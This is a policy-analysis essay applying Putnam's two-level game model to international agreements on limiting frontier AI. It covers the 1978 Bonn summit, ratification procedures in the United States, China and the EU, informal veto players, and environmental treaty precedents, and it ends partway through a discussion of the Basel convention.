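# Two-level games and AI: how domestic regulation affects international agreements

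## The two-level game and the question it raises about AI

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a government must strike a deal abroad that people at home will also accept. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the idea its standard form in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He wrote about trade, money and arms, but the model also bears on a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Some governments are building up the means to regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models, and some are also discussing those models with one another. It is not obvious whether domestic regulation helps or hinders these international talks.

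### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam's article opens with a summit of seven industrial democracies in Bonn, West Germany, in July 1978. The first oil shock had left the world economy weak. The American government wanted Germany and Japan to act as "locomotives" by stimulating their own economies so that their demand would help the others grow. The Germans and Japanese answered that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt also complained about how much imported oil Americans burned, while President Jimmy Carter's energy programme was deadlocked in Congress.

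The leaders agreed to a trade, set out in the G7 (1978) declaration. Germany said that by the end of August it would propose to its legislature extra measures worth up to 1 percent of gross national product. (A statement to the British Parliament, reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, valued 1 percent at about 13 billion marks.) Japan committed to a growth target, 7 percent according to Putnam, that was about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's result. The United States said it would raise the price Americans paid for oil to the world level by the end of 1980, and would have measures in effect by the end of 1978 to cut oil imports by about 2.5 million barrels a day by 1985.

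In each of the three countries that appeared to give way to foreign pressure, Putnam found a powerful minority that already wanted what the foreigners were demanding but was losing the argument at home. In Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry, along with the Social Democrats and the trade unions, favoured a stimulus. The Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, business and the central bank opposed it. Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end but, on Putnam's account, "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. The State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting* are consistent with this account. When Carter asked for the "most exciting figure" Germany could mention, Schmidt offered a range of half to one percent and remarked that Carter's own delegation had turned it down.

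In Japan, business interests, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency and some ruling-party politicians favored expansionary policy, while the Ministry of Finance opposed it. In Washington, key economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy, but the president's closest political aides and many in Congress did not. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil. In April 1979, Carter finally ordered gradual decontrol of oil prices, which were to reach world levels by October 1981, some months after the declaration's deadline and safely after the presidential election.

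Putnam concludes that neither foreign pressure nor domestic politics explains the result alone. The factions that wanted change would probably have kept losing without foreign pressure, and that pressure would have had no domestic support without them. A deal can tip the domestic balance by offering something no domestic bargain could supply, which Putnam calls "synergistic linkage". For example, an American who opposed higher oil prices might accept them in return for export jobs, but only Germany and Japan could deliver the faster growth abroad that would create those jobs. Foreign opinion can also change minds at home, which Putnam calls "reverberation". One German who came late to supporting the stimulus explained that even the cautious Bank for International Settlements now backed it.

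The Bonn summit is only one case, and Putnam concedes that it is hard to show that the policies would not have happened anyway. An official in Japan's defeated Finance Ministry attributed 70 percent of the outcome to foreign pressure, while one in the trade ministry guessed half. The Bonn governments were also allies. Putnam expects foreign pressure to backfire more often when people at home regard its source as an adversary, so Chinese pressure might not help American advocates of AI regulation the way American pressure helped German advocates of a stimulus.

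### Two levels and the space between them

The model divides a negotiation into two stages. Level I is the bargaining between governments over an agreement. Level II is the bargaining inside each country over whether to accept that agreement and carry it out. In practice the stages overlap. Ministers consult legislators and industries before negotiating abroad, and talks can end before anyone votes if a government expects defeat at home.

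Ratification connects the levels, and Putnam uses the word more broadly than lawyers do. It covers any domestic decision needed to endorse or implement an agreement, whether by formal vote or informal consent. A US Senate vote is ratification, but ratification can also fail because trade unions in a debtor country refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. The concept is not limited to democracies, since any group with enough power to stop an agreement effectively has a vote. Putnam does not discuss AI, but his definition would cover AI companies. If an agreement relied on developers to hand over records voluntarily, their refusal would be a failed ratification, even if the legislature had approved the agreement.

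A country's win-set is all the agreements that would be ratified there in a yes-or-no decision. The decision is yes-or-no because both sides have to ratify the same agreement, so an amendment in one capital reopens the talks. People at Level II therefore have to compare the proposed deal with what their country gets if the talks fail (the no-agreement outcome), rather than with the deal they would have written themselves. The less they mind failure, the fewer deals they will accept and the smaller the win-set.

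Without an international agreement on AI, a country can still regulate alone. *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's set of proposals for slowing the development of the most capable models, roughly estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted by itself, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. If those guesses are right, an agreement would gain much more time than halting alone, but a capable domestic regulator would still make failure to reach one somewhat less frightening. In Putnam's terms, that could shrink the win-set.

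Agreement is possible only where win-sets overlap. Putnam's example of a case where they didn't is the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, or Malvinas, before their 1982 war. Negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in one capital or the other for domestic political reasons. Once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap at all, Putnam writes, war became "virtually inevitable". Putnam gives the case only one sentence, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

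Governments also break agreements after making them, and the model distinguishes two ways this happens, a distinction that theories of cheating between states tend to miss. A government defects voluntarily when it chooses to break a promise because it benefits from doing so, and involuntarily when it cannot get the promise ratified or carried out at home. At Bonn the danger of voluntary defection should have been acute, because Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and the agreement contained no safeguards covering who acted first. Yet almost nobody in the American administration treated the pledge as irrelevant. The negotiators had worried instead about whether Carter could deliver at all. An AI agreement could fail either way. A government might secretly let a favoured company exceed a limit on training, or it might mean to enforce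 the limit but lack the law or the inspectors to do so. Other governments might be unable to tell the two apart, and Putnam notes that a government has reason to present voluntary defection as involuntary.

All this depends on not treating a country as a single mind. Putnam advised treating "the state" as a plural noun, as in "the state, they". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that one might model the most important nations as rational actors with quantifiable beliefs about AI's risks and benefits. This simplification may work for some purposes, such as asking what a state would gain by leaving a treaty, but it would have missed what happened at Bonn, where no government had one position.

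### A worked example

Suppose two countries are negotiating how far to restrict the training of the most capable AI models. The possible agreements lie on a line from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a full halt). The numbers that follow are illustrative, and the reasoning adapts a diagram in Putnam's article.

Country A can ratify anything from 20 to 60. Above 60, its legislators and companies would rather have no agreement than accept the limits. Below 20, they think a deal is too weak to be worth signing. Country B worries more about the technology and can ratify anything from 40 to 90. It would choose no deal over one at 30, perhaps because its public thinks a weak treaty would give false comfort and use up the political will for a stronger one.

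The possible deals run from 40, the higher of the two lower limits, to 60, the lower of the two upper limits. If B's legislature raises the majority it requires for approval and B's range shrinks to between 55 and 90, only deals from 55 to 60 remain. If the negotiators always split the difference, the agreement moves from 50 to 57.5, in the direction B prefers. Putnam traces this effect to the economist Thomas Schelling's claim that a negotiator can benefit from having less freedom to make concessions. But if B's range shrinks further, to between 65 and 90, no deal is possible, because A won't accept more than 60 and B won't accept less than 65.

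Neither country can see the other's range. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics, and every negotiator has a motive to exaggerate the difficulties at home. If B can ratify 55 but insists on 65, the talks may collapse even though a deal was possible. They may also collapse if B is telling the truth and A thinks it is bluffing.

Real proposals lie far apart on such a line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) belongs near 100, because it would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence. The measures the two governments have actually discussed are at or close to 0. Though useful, they wouldn't limit anyone's training. In September, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two had agreed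 on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described the plan before the November summit in Shenzhen as a dialogue that would share testing methods and include a direct alert line for serious incidents.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, and the analyst Paul Triolo disagree about whether the talks should aim higher. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, McGuire wants agreements that constrain AI development in both countries, while Triolo has in mind a mechanism for managing crises. Showing the possible agreements on a single line also oversimplifies the problem. Governments can trade limits on training against inspections, chip exports or something unrelated to AI, and Putnam shows that such packages can allow deals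 that neither side could ratify issue by issue.

### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam names three determinants of the size of a win-set: preferences and coalitions at home, domestic institutions, and the strategies of the negotiators.

A divided country can be easier to deal with than a united one. Suppose 100 voters are considering two possible agreements, X and Y. Forty-five like X but would rather have no agreement than Y. Another 45 like Y but would rather have no agreement than X. The last ten prefer Y to X, but prefer either to no agreement. In a yes-or-no vote on each agreement, X and Y would both pass with 55 votes, so the negotiator could get either one ratified. Now suppose the first 90 voters all like X and reject Y, while the last ten keep the same preferences. X would pass unanimously and Y would get only ten votes, so the negotiator could offer only X.

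This works only when people disagree about what they want from an agreement. When everyone at home wants the same thing and they differ only in how far they would risk a breakdown to get it, division strengthens the hawks. An AI agreement could produce either pattern. Some people might oppose a limit on training as too strict and others as too lax, as happened with the Versailles Treaty in 1919, or the domestic argument might be mainly about how much to concede to a rival.

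Institutions matter because they determine how much domestic support an agreement needs. A two-thirds requirement almost always leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority, and party discipline enlarges the win-set by letting a leader count on votes. Changing the procedure can also enlarge it. After Congress failed to ratify part of an earlier trade deal, the US Trade Act of 1974 guaranteed the next one a yes-or-no vote, partly to reassure foreign governments that Congress would not reject or change parts of it.

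Finally, negotiators can try to change the win-set themselves. They can win support with favours, as the Carter White House did when it offered public works projects to senators who were wavering over the Panama Canal treaty. A small concession to someone whose vote is in doubt can help more than a large one to the whole country. Negotiators can also explain to the other side what is politically possible at home. Before Bonn, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to explain that immediate decontrol of oil prices was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was not. Negotiators can also refuse terms that both sides would accept. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have lived with those reservations, but Woodrow Wilson rejected them.

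### What "a strong regulator" can mean

A regulator might be one of the bodies that must consent to an agreement, the body that has to carry it out, or the reason people at home feel safe without one. Which of these roles matters most depends on what a "strong" regulator means. Putnam complained that earlier scholars had ranked states along an "ambiguous continuum" of strength that came close to explaining outcomes by definition. The same complaint applies to calling AI regulators strong without defining the word, which can mean at least four different things.

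**Legal authority** is the power to make developers do something, such as submit a model for testing or hold back a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does not have this power. As Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains, CAISI issues no licenses and tests leading companies' models under voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers, but does not require them, to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Other parts of the US government do have legal authority, and officials used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5.

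**The ability to monitor and enforce** depends on staff, expertise, access and equipment. CAISI does better here, since it has more expertise in testing such models than any other part of the US government. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the bodies that understand the models are often not the ones that can give orders. Expertise is also easily lost, as when the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job in April 2026. A new law would not close the gap by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under a proposed US framework with mandatory testing before release, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. Legal authority,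 expertise and means of enforcement together make up a state's regulatory capacity.

**Stringency** is how demanding the rules are, and it can vary independently of capacity. The most demanding of AI Futures Project's options, a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, is also fairly simple to enforce, so a state with modest capacity might adopt it. Another option would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The option that AI Futures Project tentatively regards as ideal would let development continue while independent assessors judged the risk acceptable, with a limit such as 1 percent existential risk a month. That could permit much more than a pause does, but it would need far more skilled supervision.

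**Autonomy** is the extent to which officials can act without the consent of companies, legislators or voters. AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could impose some limits under its own authority, but that an agency with power to compel audits may need an act of Congress. In Putnam's model, a government with more autonomy tends to have a larger win-set but a weaker bargaining position.

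A regulator could be strong in all four senses and still be unable to check what another country is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes a domestic regulator, which has legal authority over companies within its borders and little reach beyond them, from a treaty's verification body, which would need authority to inspect in every signatory state.

### Two questions

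Do strong national regulators make international AI agreements easier or harder to reach? Proposals for AI governance often imply an answer, without arguing for it, by putting either domestic regulation or international coordination first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with domestic regulation. An international agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes, and countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. AI Futures Project had earlier imagined international coordination arriving before serious domestic regulation, but now thinks it may be good to start at home and expand from there, partly because China might follow suit. In the worked example, that is a hope that regulation in one country would move the other country's range. The opposite fear is that domestic rules would become limits that a negotiator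 could not trade away.

The other question is whether scenario planners can treat national regulatory capacity and international coordination as one axis or need two. A scenario axis is an uncertain factor, ranging between two extremes, that planners use to distinguish the possible futures they are planning for. A single axis for AI governance would run from weak national regulators and no coordination between governments to strong regulators and close coordination.

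A single axis is adequate only if national regulation and international coordination rise and fall together. Otherwise, it hides futures with strong national regulators but no coordination, or with coordination but weak national regulators. Recent history gives the single axis some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how, since 2023, the US federal government has come to oppose state regulation of the most capable models while international meetings have also changed direction. But the same change in political mood could have caused both shifts, without either causing the other. Washington and Beijing also agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, three months after an executive order kept American testing voluntary, which is a modest example of coordination without a strong national regulator.

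## Who would have to approve an AI agreement in the United States, China and the European Union

A hotline for AI incidents, like the one the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, needs very little domestic approval, while a binding limit on training would need a great deal. A government's win-set can therefore be large for one kind of AI agreement and almost empty for another, depending on how many veto players (people or bodies that must consent before policy can change) each agreement involves.

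Very few published studies explicitly apply Putnam's model to AI. More often, studies describe each country's policy and then the talks between them. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from the American government's Sandia National Laboratories, has a chapter each on American policy, Chinese policy and the bilateral talks. Its chapter on obstacles covers competition between the two AI industries, the role of the United Nations and differences in values. These are all disagreements between the countries, whereas Putnam would also look for disagreements inside them. The approval procedures described below are matters of law, but sorting officials and companies into veto players, implementers and advisers applies Putnam's ideas in a way that the AI literature has barely tested.

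### The United States

Under the US Constitution, the president negotiates a treaty and two thirds of the senators present must consent to it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told members of Congress that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

Presidents have largely given up trying, according to the figures that Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, collected:

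| President | Treaties sent to the Senate | Executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | about 23 a year | 257 a year |
| George W. Bush | about 12 a year | 230 a year |
| Barack Obama | about 5 a year | 148 a year |
| Donald Trump, first term | 5 in three and a half years | 68 to 108 a year |
| Joe Biden, to the end of 2022 | 3 in all | 62 to 75 a year |

The executive agreements in the last two rows are only those that the State Department published, so the table probably overstates the recent fall.

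An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the president concludes without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) puts the share of American agreements made this way since the late 1930s at well over 90 percent. The three scholars sued for the memos the State Department uses to report these agreements to Congress, and received 5,689 covering 1989 to 2017, or about 200 a year.

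The president can make an executive agreement in several ways. Most commonly, Congress passes a statute that authorises a type of agreement in advance, usually with little concrete guidance, and the president can then bind the country before Congress knows that a particular agreement exists. Congress can also approve a finished agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it does with major trade deals. An earlier treaty may also authorise the agreement. Finally, the president may rely on constitutional powers alone, although most commentators think that this works only for narrow matters such as recognising a foreign government or settling claims. A cap on what private companies may train would probably not qualify, and no existing statute obviously authorises the president to agree to one.

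Presidents can also make agreements that are not legally binding. Bradley and colleagues built two databases containing more than 3,000 such agreements, and they stress that the real total is larger. The executive branch maintains that it can make them on practically any subject, and it needs no vote in Congress. An official at the Federal Trade Commission described the internal check as an exchange of emails with the State Department, which might ask the agency to change "shall" to "intend to". The Obama administration insisted that the Iran deal and the emissions targets in the Paris climate agreement be non-binding, because otherwise the United States probably could not have joined either. In 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping reached an understanding, without a Senate vote, that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman consider this the most significant result of the early US-China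 talks on AI.

In Putnam's terms, a non-binding agreement enlarges the American win-set by removing most of the ratifiers. But it gives the other side less to rely on, because no court can enforce it and a later president can drop it more easily. Bradley and colleagues add that a legislative vote shows foreign governments how broad the support for an agreement is, which an official's word cannot do. Vladimir Putin seems to have reasoned this way about a weapons reduction agreement that took effect in 2003. George W. Bush proposed a non-binding text, but Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed.

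Even after approval, an agreement may not be enforceable in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018) explains that many treaties and executive agreements are not self-executing, so American officials cannot enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation. For example, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals whom state authorities had not told of their right to consular help. President Bush directed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas because no statute had turned the international obligation into domestic law and the president could not do so alone. This was involuntary defection in Putnam's sense, because the federal government intended to comply but Texas prevented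 it.

A limit on training would probably face the same problem. Even if 67 senators approved it, the government would need a law compelling companies to obey, which requires majorities in both houses and the president's signature. No new law is needed if existing law allows the government to carry out the agreement. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury on that basis, without a Senate vote.

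### American AI law after the midterms

As of early December 2026, there is no such law for the most capable AI models, and federal testing before release remains voluntary. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a bipartisan House proposal in June that would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a Senate draft that went further. It would also override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. By the end of September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one about AI's effect on electricity bills.

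The binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the website AI Law Tracker.

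President Trump has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that six months after he warned them not to, some were increasingly doing so. An earlier Senate attempt to freeze state regulation failed in 2025. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz and abandoned it within 24 hours, which killed the proposal.

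The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed who would vote on any agreement that goes to Congress from January 2027, when the new members take office. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the new House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the new Senate, with a few seats missing from the count. On those figures, the Democrats would need about 12 more votes in the Senate to approve a treaty. They would need about five more to pass implementing legislation, if the Senate keeps its usual 60-vote threshold for ending debate. Trump would also have to sign that legislation, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses and the Democrats are 34 votes short of that in the House.

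The Democrats can now block an agreement that needs legislation, but cannot carry one out without the president, who also decides whether to negotiate at all. They also gain control of committees and the power to issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects them to press the Commerce Department over its approval of advanced AI chip exports to China, which Democrats have already begun to investigate. One obvious trade in an AI agreement would be to offer China more chips in return for limits or inspections, but the new majority may be hard to persuade to accept more chip exports.

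The majority is not united on AI either. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy contrasts Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to curb the development of superintelligence, with Representative Scott Peters, a moderate who called the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". No one has yet presented them with an agreement to consider, so it is unclear whether this division would enlarge or shrink the American win-set.

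### China

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The committee has roughly 170 members and acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions. The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates the agreements, and the state president acts on the committee's decision.

China's 1990 treaty procedure law defines which agreements count as important. These include political, border and extradition treaties, any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law, and any agreement whose parties have said they will ratify it. Many other agreements need only the State Council's approval, and some need only a ministry's signature. A promise to exchange information about incidents could probably stay at those lower levels. A binding limit on training would probably go to the Standing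 Committee, either as a political treaty or because the other side would ask for ratification.

The Standing Committee would be unlikely to reject an agreement that the Communist Party's leaders had endorsed. The harder ratification comes earlier, when the leaders decide whether to endorse it. The party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, sets foreign policy, and ministries argue their cases before an agreement reaches a vote. The foreign ministry would want an agreement that raises China's standing. The ministries for industry, science and economic planning have spent years helping Chinese AI companies catch up, and might think a cap would lock in an American lead. The security services and the military would have views on inspectors. Outsiders can mostly only guess how much influence each would have.

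China has used the gap between signing and ratifying before. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it. The United States signed on the same day, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The formal obstacles were quite different, but both countries agreed to a test ban in international negotiations (Level I) and then did not ratify it at home (Level II).

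The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, is the closest thing China has to a national AI regulator. It is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace, so it is part of the leadership's apparatus. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't cover research and development that stays inside a company. The regulator therefore has power over what the public can use, but it would need new powers, or another ministry's help, to enforce a limit on training.

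Provincial and city governments would affect how well China carried out an agreement. They compete to attract AI companies and data centres, which bring jobs and investment. A local official who warned a favoured company about an inspection could cause China to violate the agreement without anyone in Beijing intending it.

### The European Union

The EU negotiates as a bloc wherever an international agreement could affect its common rules, and since 2024 the AI Act has made many of those rules apply to AI. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends opening talks. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, authorises them and can issue directives to the negotiator. It later decides whether to sign and whether to conclude the agreement, usually with the votes of at least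 15 member states that together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty under a mandate of this kind.

The European Parliament must consent to any agreement on matters where it shares legislative power with the Council, as it did for the AI Act. It cannot amend the text, so it faces the yes-or-no choice in Putnam's model. It sometimes refuses, as in 2012, when it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39 after the EU and 22 of its member states had signed. A member state or an EU institution can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement fits the EU's treaties, and an adverse opinion blocks the agreement unless its text or the treaties change.

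The European Commission needs the member states' approval even for non-binding agreements, which American presidents use to avoid Congress. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not approved it first.

The Commission must also enforce the AI Act as written, so it cannot promise a foreign government to enforce it less strictly against that country's developers. It may share confidential information with foreign regulators only if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality, a condition that would affect any scheme for exchanging test results. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can change that figure to match an international standard unless Parliament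 or the Council objects.

The Council and Parliament have more freedom than the Commission. They could accept a deal that overrode parts of the AI Act, because an agreement that the EU has properly concluded ranks above its ordinary legislation. They would still need new law to limit training, since the Act places duties on companies that sell or supply models in Europe but does not cap the models' capabilities.

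Including military AI in an agreement would add more veto players, because the Act excludes it and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Every member state would probably have to ratify an agreement that covered both civilian and military models. The EU's trade agreement with Canada was a mixed agreement of this kind, and in October 2016 the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, delayed its signing for about two weeks.

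Applying these rules to three possible agreements gives roughly the following picture.

| Agreement | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A channel for reporting incidents | President or an agency, without Congress | Party leaders and ministries, probably with no vote | Commission, with the Council's approval |
| Exchange of confidential test results | An agency, and developers unless a law compels them | State Council or ministries, and security agencies | Commission and Council, with guarantees of confidentiality |
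| A binding limit on training | 67 senators or both houses, then implementing legislation | Party leaders, then the Standing Committee | Council and Parliament, then new legislation; perhaps all 27 member states |

### Those who have no formal vote

The list of informal ratifiers, who have no vote but could still stop an AI agreement from working, is long.

AI developers hold the models, the training records and most of the people who understand them. They can withhold their cooperation and try to influence formal ratifiers. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, while Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, both company records. Transformer also reported that a political fund called Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million by early 2026 to support candidates it considered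 "pro-AI". These sums measure effort, not how many votes it changed. The companies also disagree with one another, so a negotiator might win over some developers by accepting rules that they already follow but their competitors do not.

Chip makers would matter most if an agreement relied on counting chips or building checks into them. They would have to report sales, or change their designs, to help enforce a limit that might reduce demand for their products. Nvidia's spending on lobbying rose from $80,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to $1.9 million a year later. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, is in Taiwan, so an agreement that satisfied Washington, Beijing and Brussels could still depend on a company outside all three.

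Cloud companies rent out the computers that run many AI models, and can see which customers use enough computers to train a large model. An inspector would want records of this use, but the companies have promised their customers confidentiality, and several also develop their own models.

Security agencies may be the hardest to satisfy. Inspectors in a data centre might come across military or intelligence work, and an agency that objects can usually keep them out by classifying the site. Agencies can also put pressure on developers, as the US Department of Defense did early in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the same week, Transformer reported that the Commerce Department and the White House appeared to be feuding over new rules for chip exports, so a foreign negotiator would have heard different US positions on chips depending on whom they asked.

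US states are on this list because federal promises do not automatically override state law. Federal statutes and treaties that take effect as domestic law override conflicting state rules, but non-binding agreements do not. If a president promised other countries a uniform American testing regime without going through Congress, California and Illinois could keep their own. Both congressional drafts would weaken the states' position by overriding their laws. But Illinois's yearly audits could give an international monitor evidence that no federal body currently has the power to demand.

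### Where a national AI regulator comes in

AI regulators in the United States, China and the European Union have no formal vote on international agreements. They affect ratification in other ways, which differ considerably between the three.

In the United States, the federal testing centre, CAISI, is mainly an adviser. It can tell negotiators which limits are measurable, and it could monitor compliance by developers who agree to its tests. WilmerHale reports that CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and expects the new Congress to ask how changes in staff and leadership have affected its capacity and independence. If the Senate draft on blocking unsafe models became law, whichever body received that power could carry out some agreements directly. The president might then be able to make a binding promise within the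 statute without asking Congress for new legislation.

In the EU the regulator is close to the negotiations, because the AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of such models and, in serious cases, order them to withdraw a model from the European market. The officials who would have to carry out an agreement can therefore help draft it and warn early about terms they could not enforce, though they also have their own rules to defend. In China, the internet regulator's position inside the party also lets it make its case to the leaders before they commit themselves, although it would compete with ministries that have more interest in growth.

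A regulator that doubts its own capacity can weaken an agreement without opposing it. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that the agency usually prefers non-binding agreements because it lacks dedicated funding or a legislative mandate. It does not want to be bound "if we can't proceed because our funding is cut". An AI regulator with few staff and no power to compel developers would have the same reason to ask for non-binding wording, such as "intend to" instead of "shall".

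## The case that strong regulators make agreements easier

A regulator with secure funding and legal power over AI developers would have less reason to ask for "intend to" instead of "shall" in an agreement. Foreign governments might also be more willing to sign, since they would have more reason to expect the other side to keep its commitments. Scholars of finance and the environment worked out most of this argument before negotiations on AI began, and applying it to AI is largely inference. AI researchers have directly argued, though, that an AI agreement would need national bodies to carry it out.

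### Promises that a government can keep

Suppose country A offers to limit what its companies train and asks country B to do the same. B would gain 100 if A kept its promise, but would lose 60 from its own limits whether A kept it or not. If B thinks A will keep its promise with probability *p*, B's expected gain is 100*p* − 60, so it should accept only if *p* is at least 0.6. B would refuse if *p* were 0.5, because it would expect to lose 10, but would accept the same terms if *p* were 0.9, because it would expect to gain 30.

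The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a regulator in one country could enlarge another country's win-set. B may believe A is sincere and still doubt that it will comply. If A lacks the necessary law or inspectors, it will defect involuntarily, as the negotiators at Bonn feared Carter would.

But a regulator affects only part of *p*, because A must be willing as well as able to deliver. Suppose B thinks A has a 95 percent chance of being able to keep its promise and, independently, a 60 percent chance of still wanting to. The chance of both is 57 percent, so B refuses even though A's regulator is excellent.

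B can also protect itself by paying in stages. If it pays 30 at the start and the other 30 only after A has delivered, it loses 30 rather than 60 when A fails. It then breaks even when *p* is about 43 percent, so it would accept the partner it refused when *p* was 50 percent. Paying in stages can therefore make up for some weakness in A's regulator, provided B can tell whether A has delivered.

### The mercury treaty and three that the United States has not joined

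Four treaties on hazardous substances offer a rough test of whether legal authority matters. The United States signed all four, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was its main regulator for each.

| Convention | Subject | US signature | New US law thought necessary? | US status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Trade in hazardous waste | 1990 | Yes | Not a party |
| Rotterdam | Trade in hazardous chemicals | 1998 | Yes | Not a party |
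| Stockholm | Long-lasting toxic chemicals | 2001 | Yes | Not a party |
| Minamata | Mercury | 2013 | No | Party |

The United States signed and accepted the Minamata Convention on the same day, 6 November 2013, before any other country had joined. In a statement quoted in UNEP's *Global Treaty on Mercury Pollution Gets Boost from United States* (2013), the State Department said the government could meet its obligations "under existing legislative and regulatory authority". According to Yang (2015), in *The Minamata Convention on Mercury and the Future of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, this existing authority was the main reason the United States could join so quickly. The State Department's practice is to delay the final step of joining until the government has all the legal authority it needs to comply.

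U.S. ratification of the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions has stalled for lack of that authority. Congressional Research Service's *Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (2013) identifies two American laws, one on toxic substances and one on pesticides, that Congress would have to amend before ratification. Members introduced bills to do so in five of the six Congresses between 2001 and 2012, and none passed. Few people objected to ratification itself. President Clinton told the Senate, in a message printed by the U.S. Congress, that all relevant agencies supported early ratification of the Rotterdam Convention and that he understood affected industries and interest groups did too. The dispute was about how to amend the laws, especially whether Congress or the EPA would decide what to do when the treaties added more chemicals.

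Basel is the most useful of the four cases because the Senate was not the obstacle. It approved the convention by unanimous consent in August 1992. But the administration of George H. W. Bush had told senators that it would not complete ratification until Congress filled three gaps in the law. The EPA could not block a shipment because the receiving country would handle the waste badly, could not ensure the return of illegal shipments, and had no power over exports of household waste or some other wastes that the convention treats as hazardous. Congress never passed the legislation, and the United States still has not joined the convention, which has almost 190 parties.

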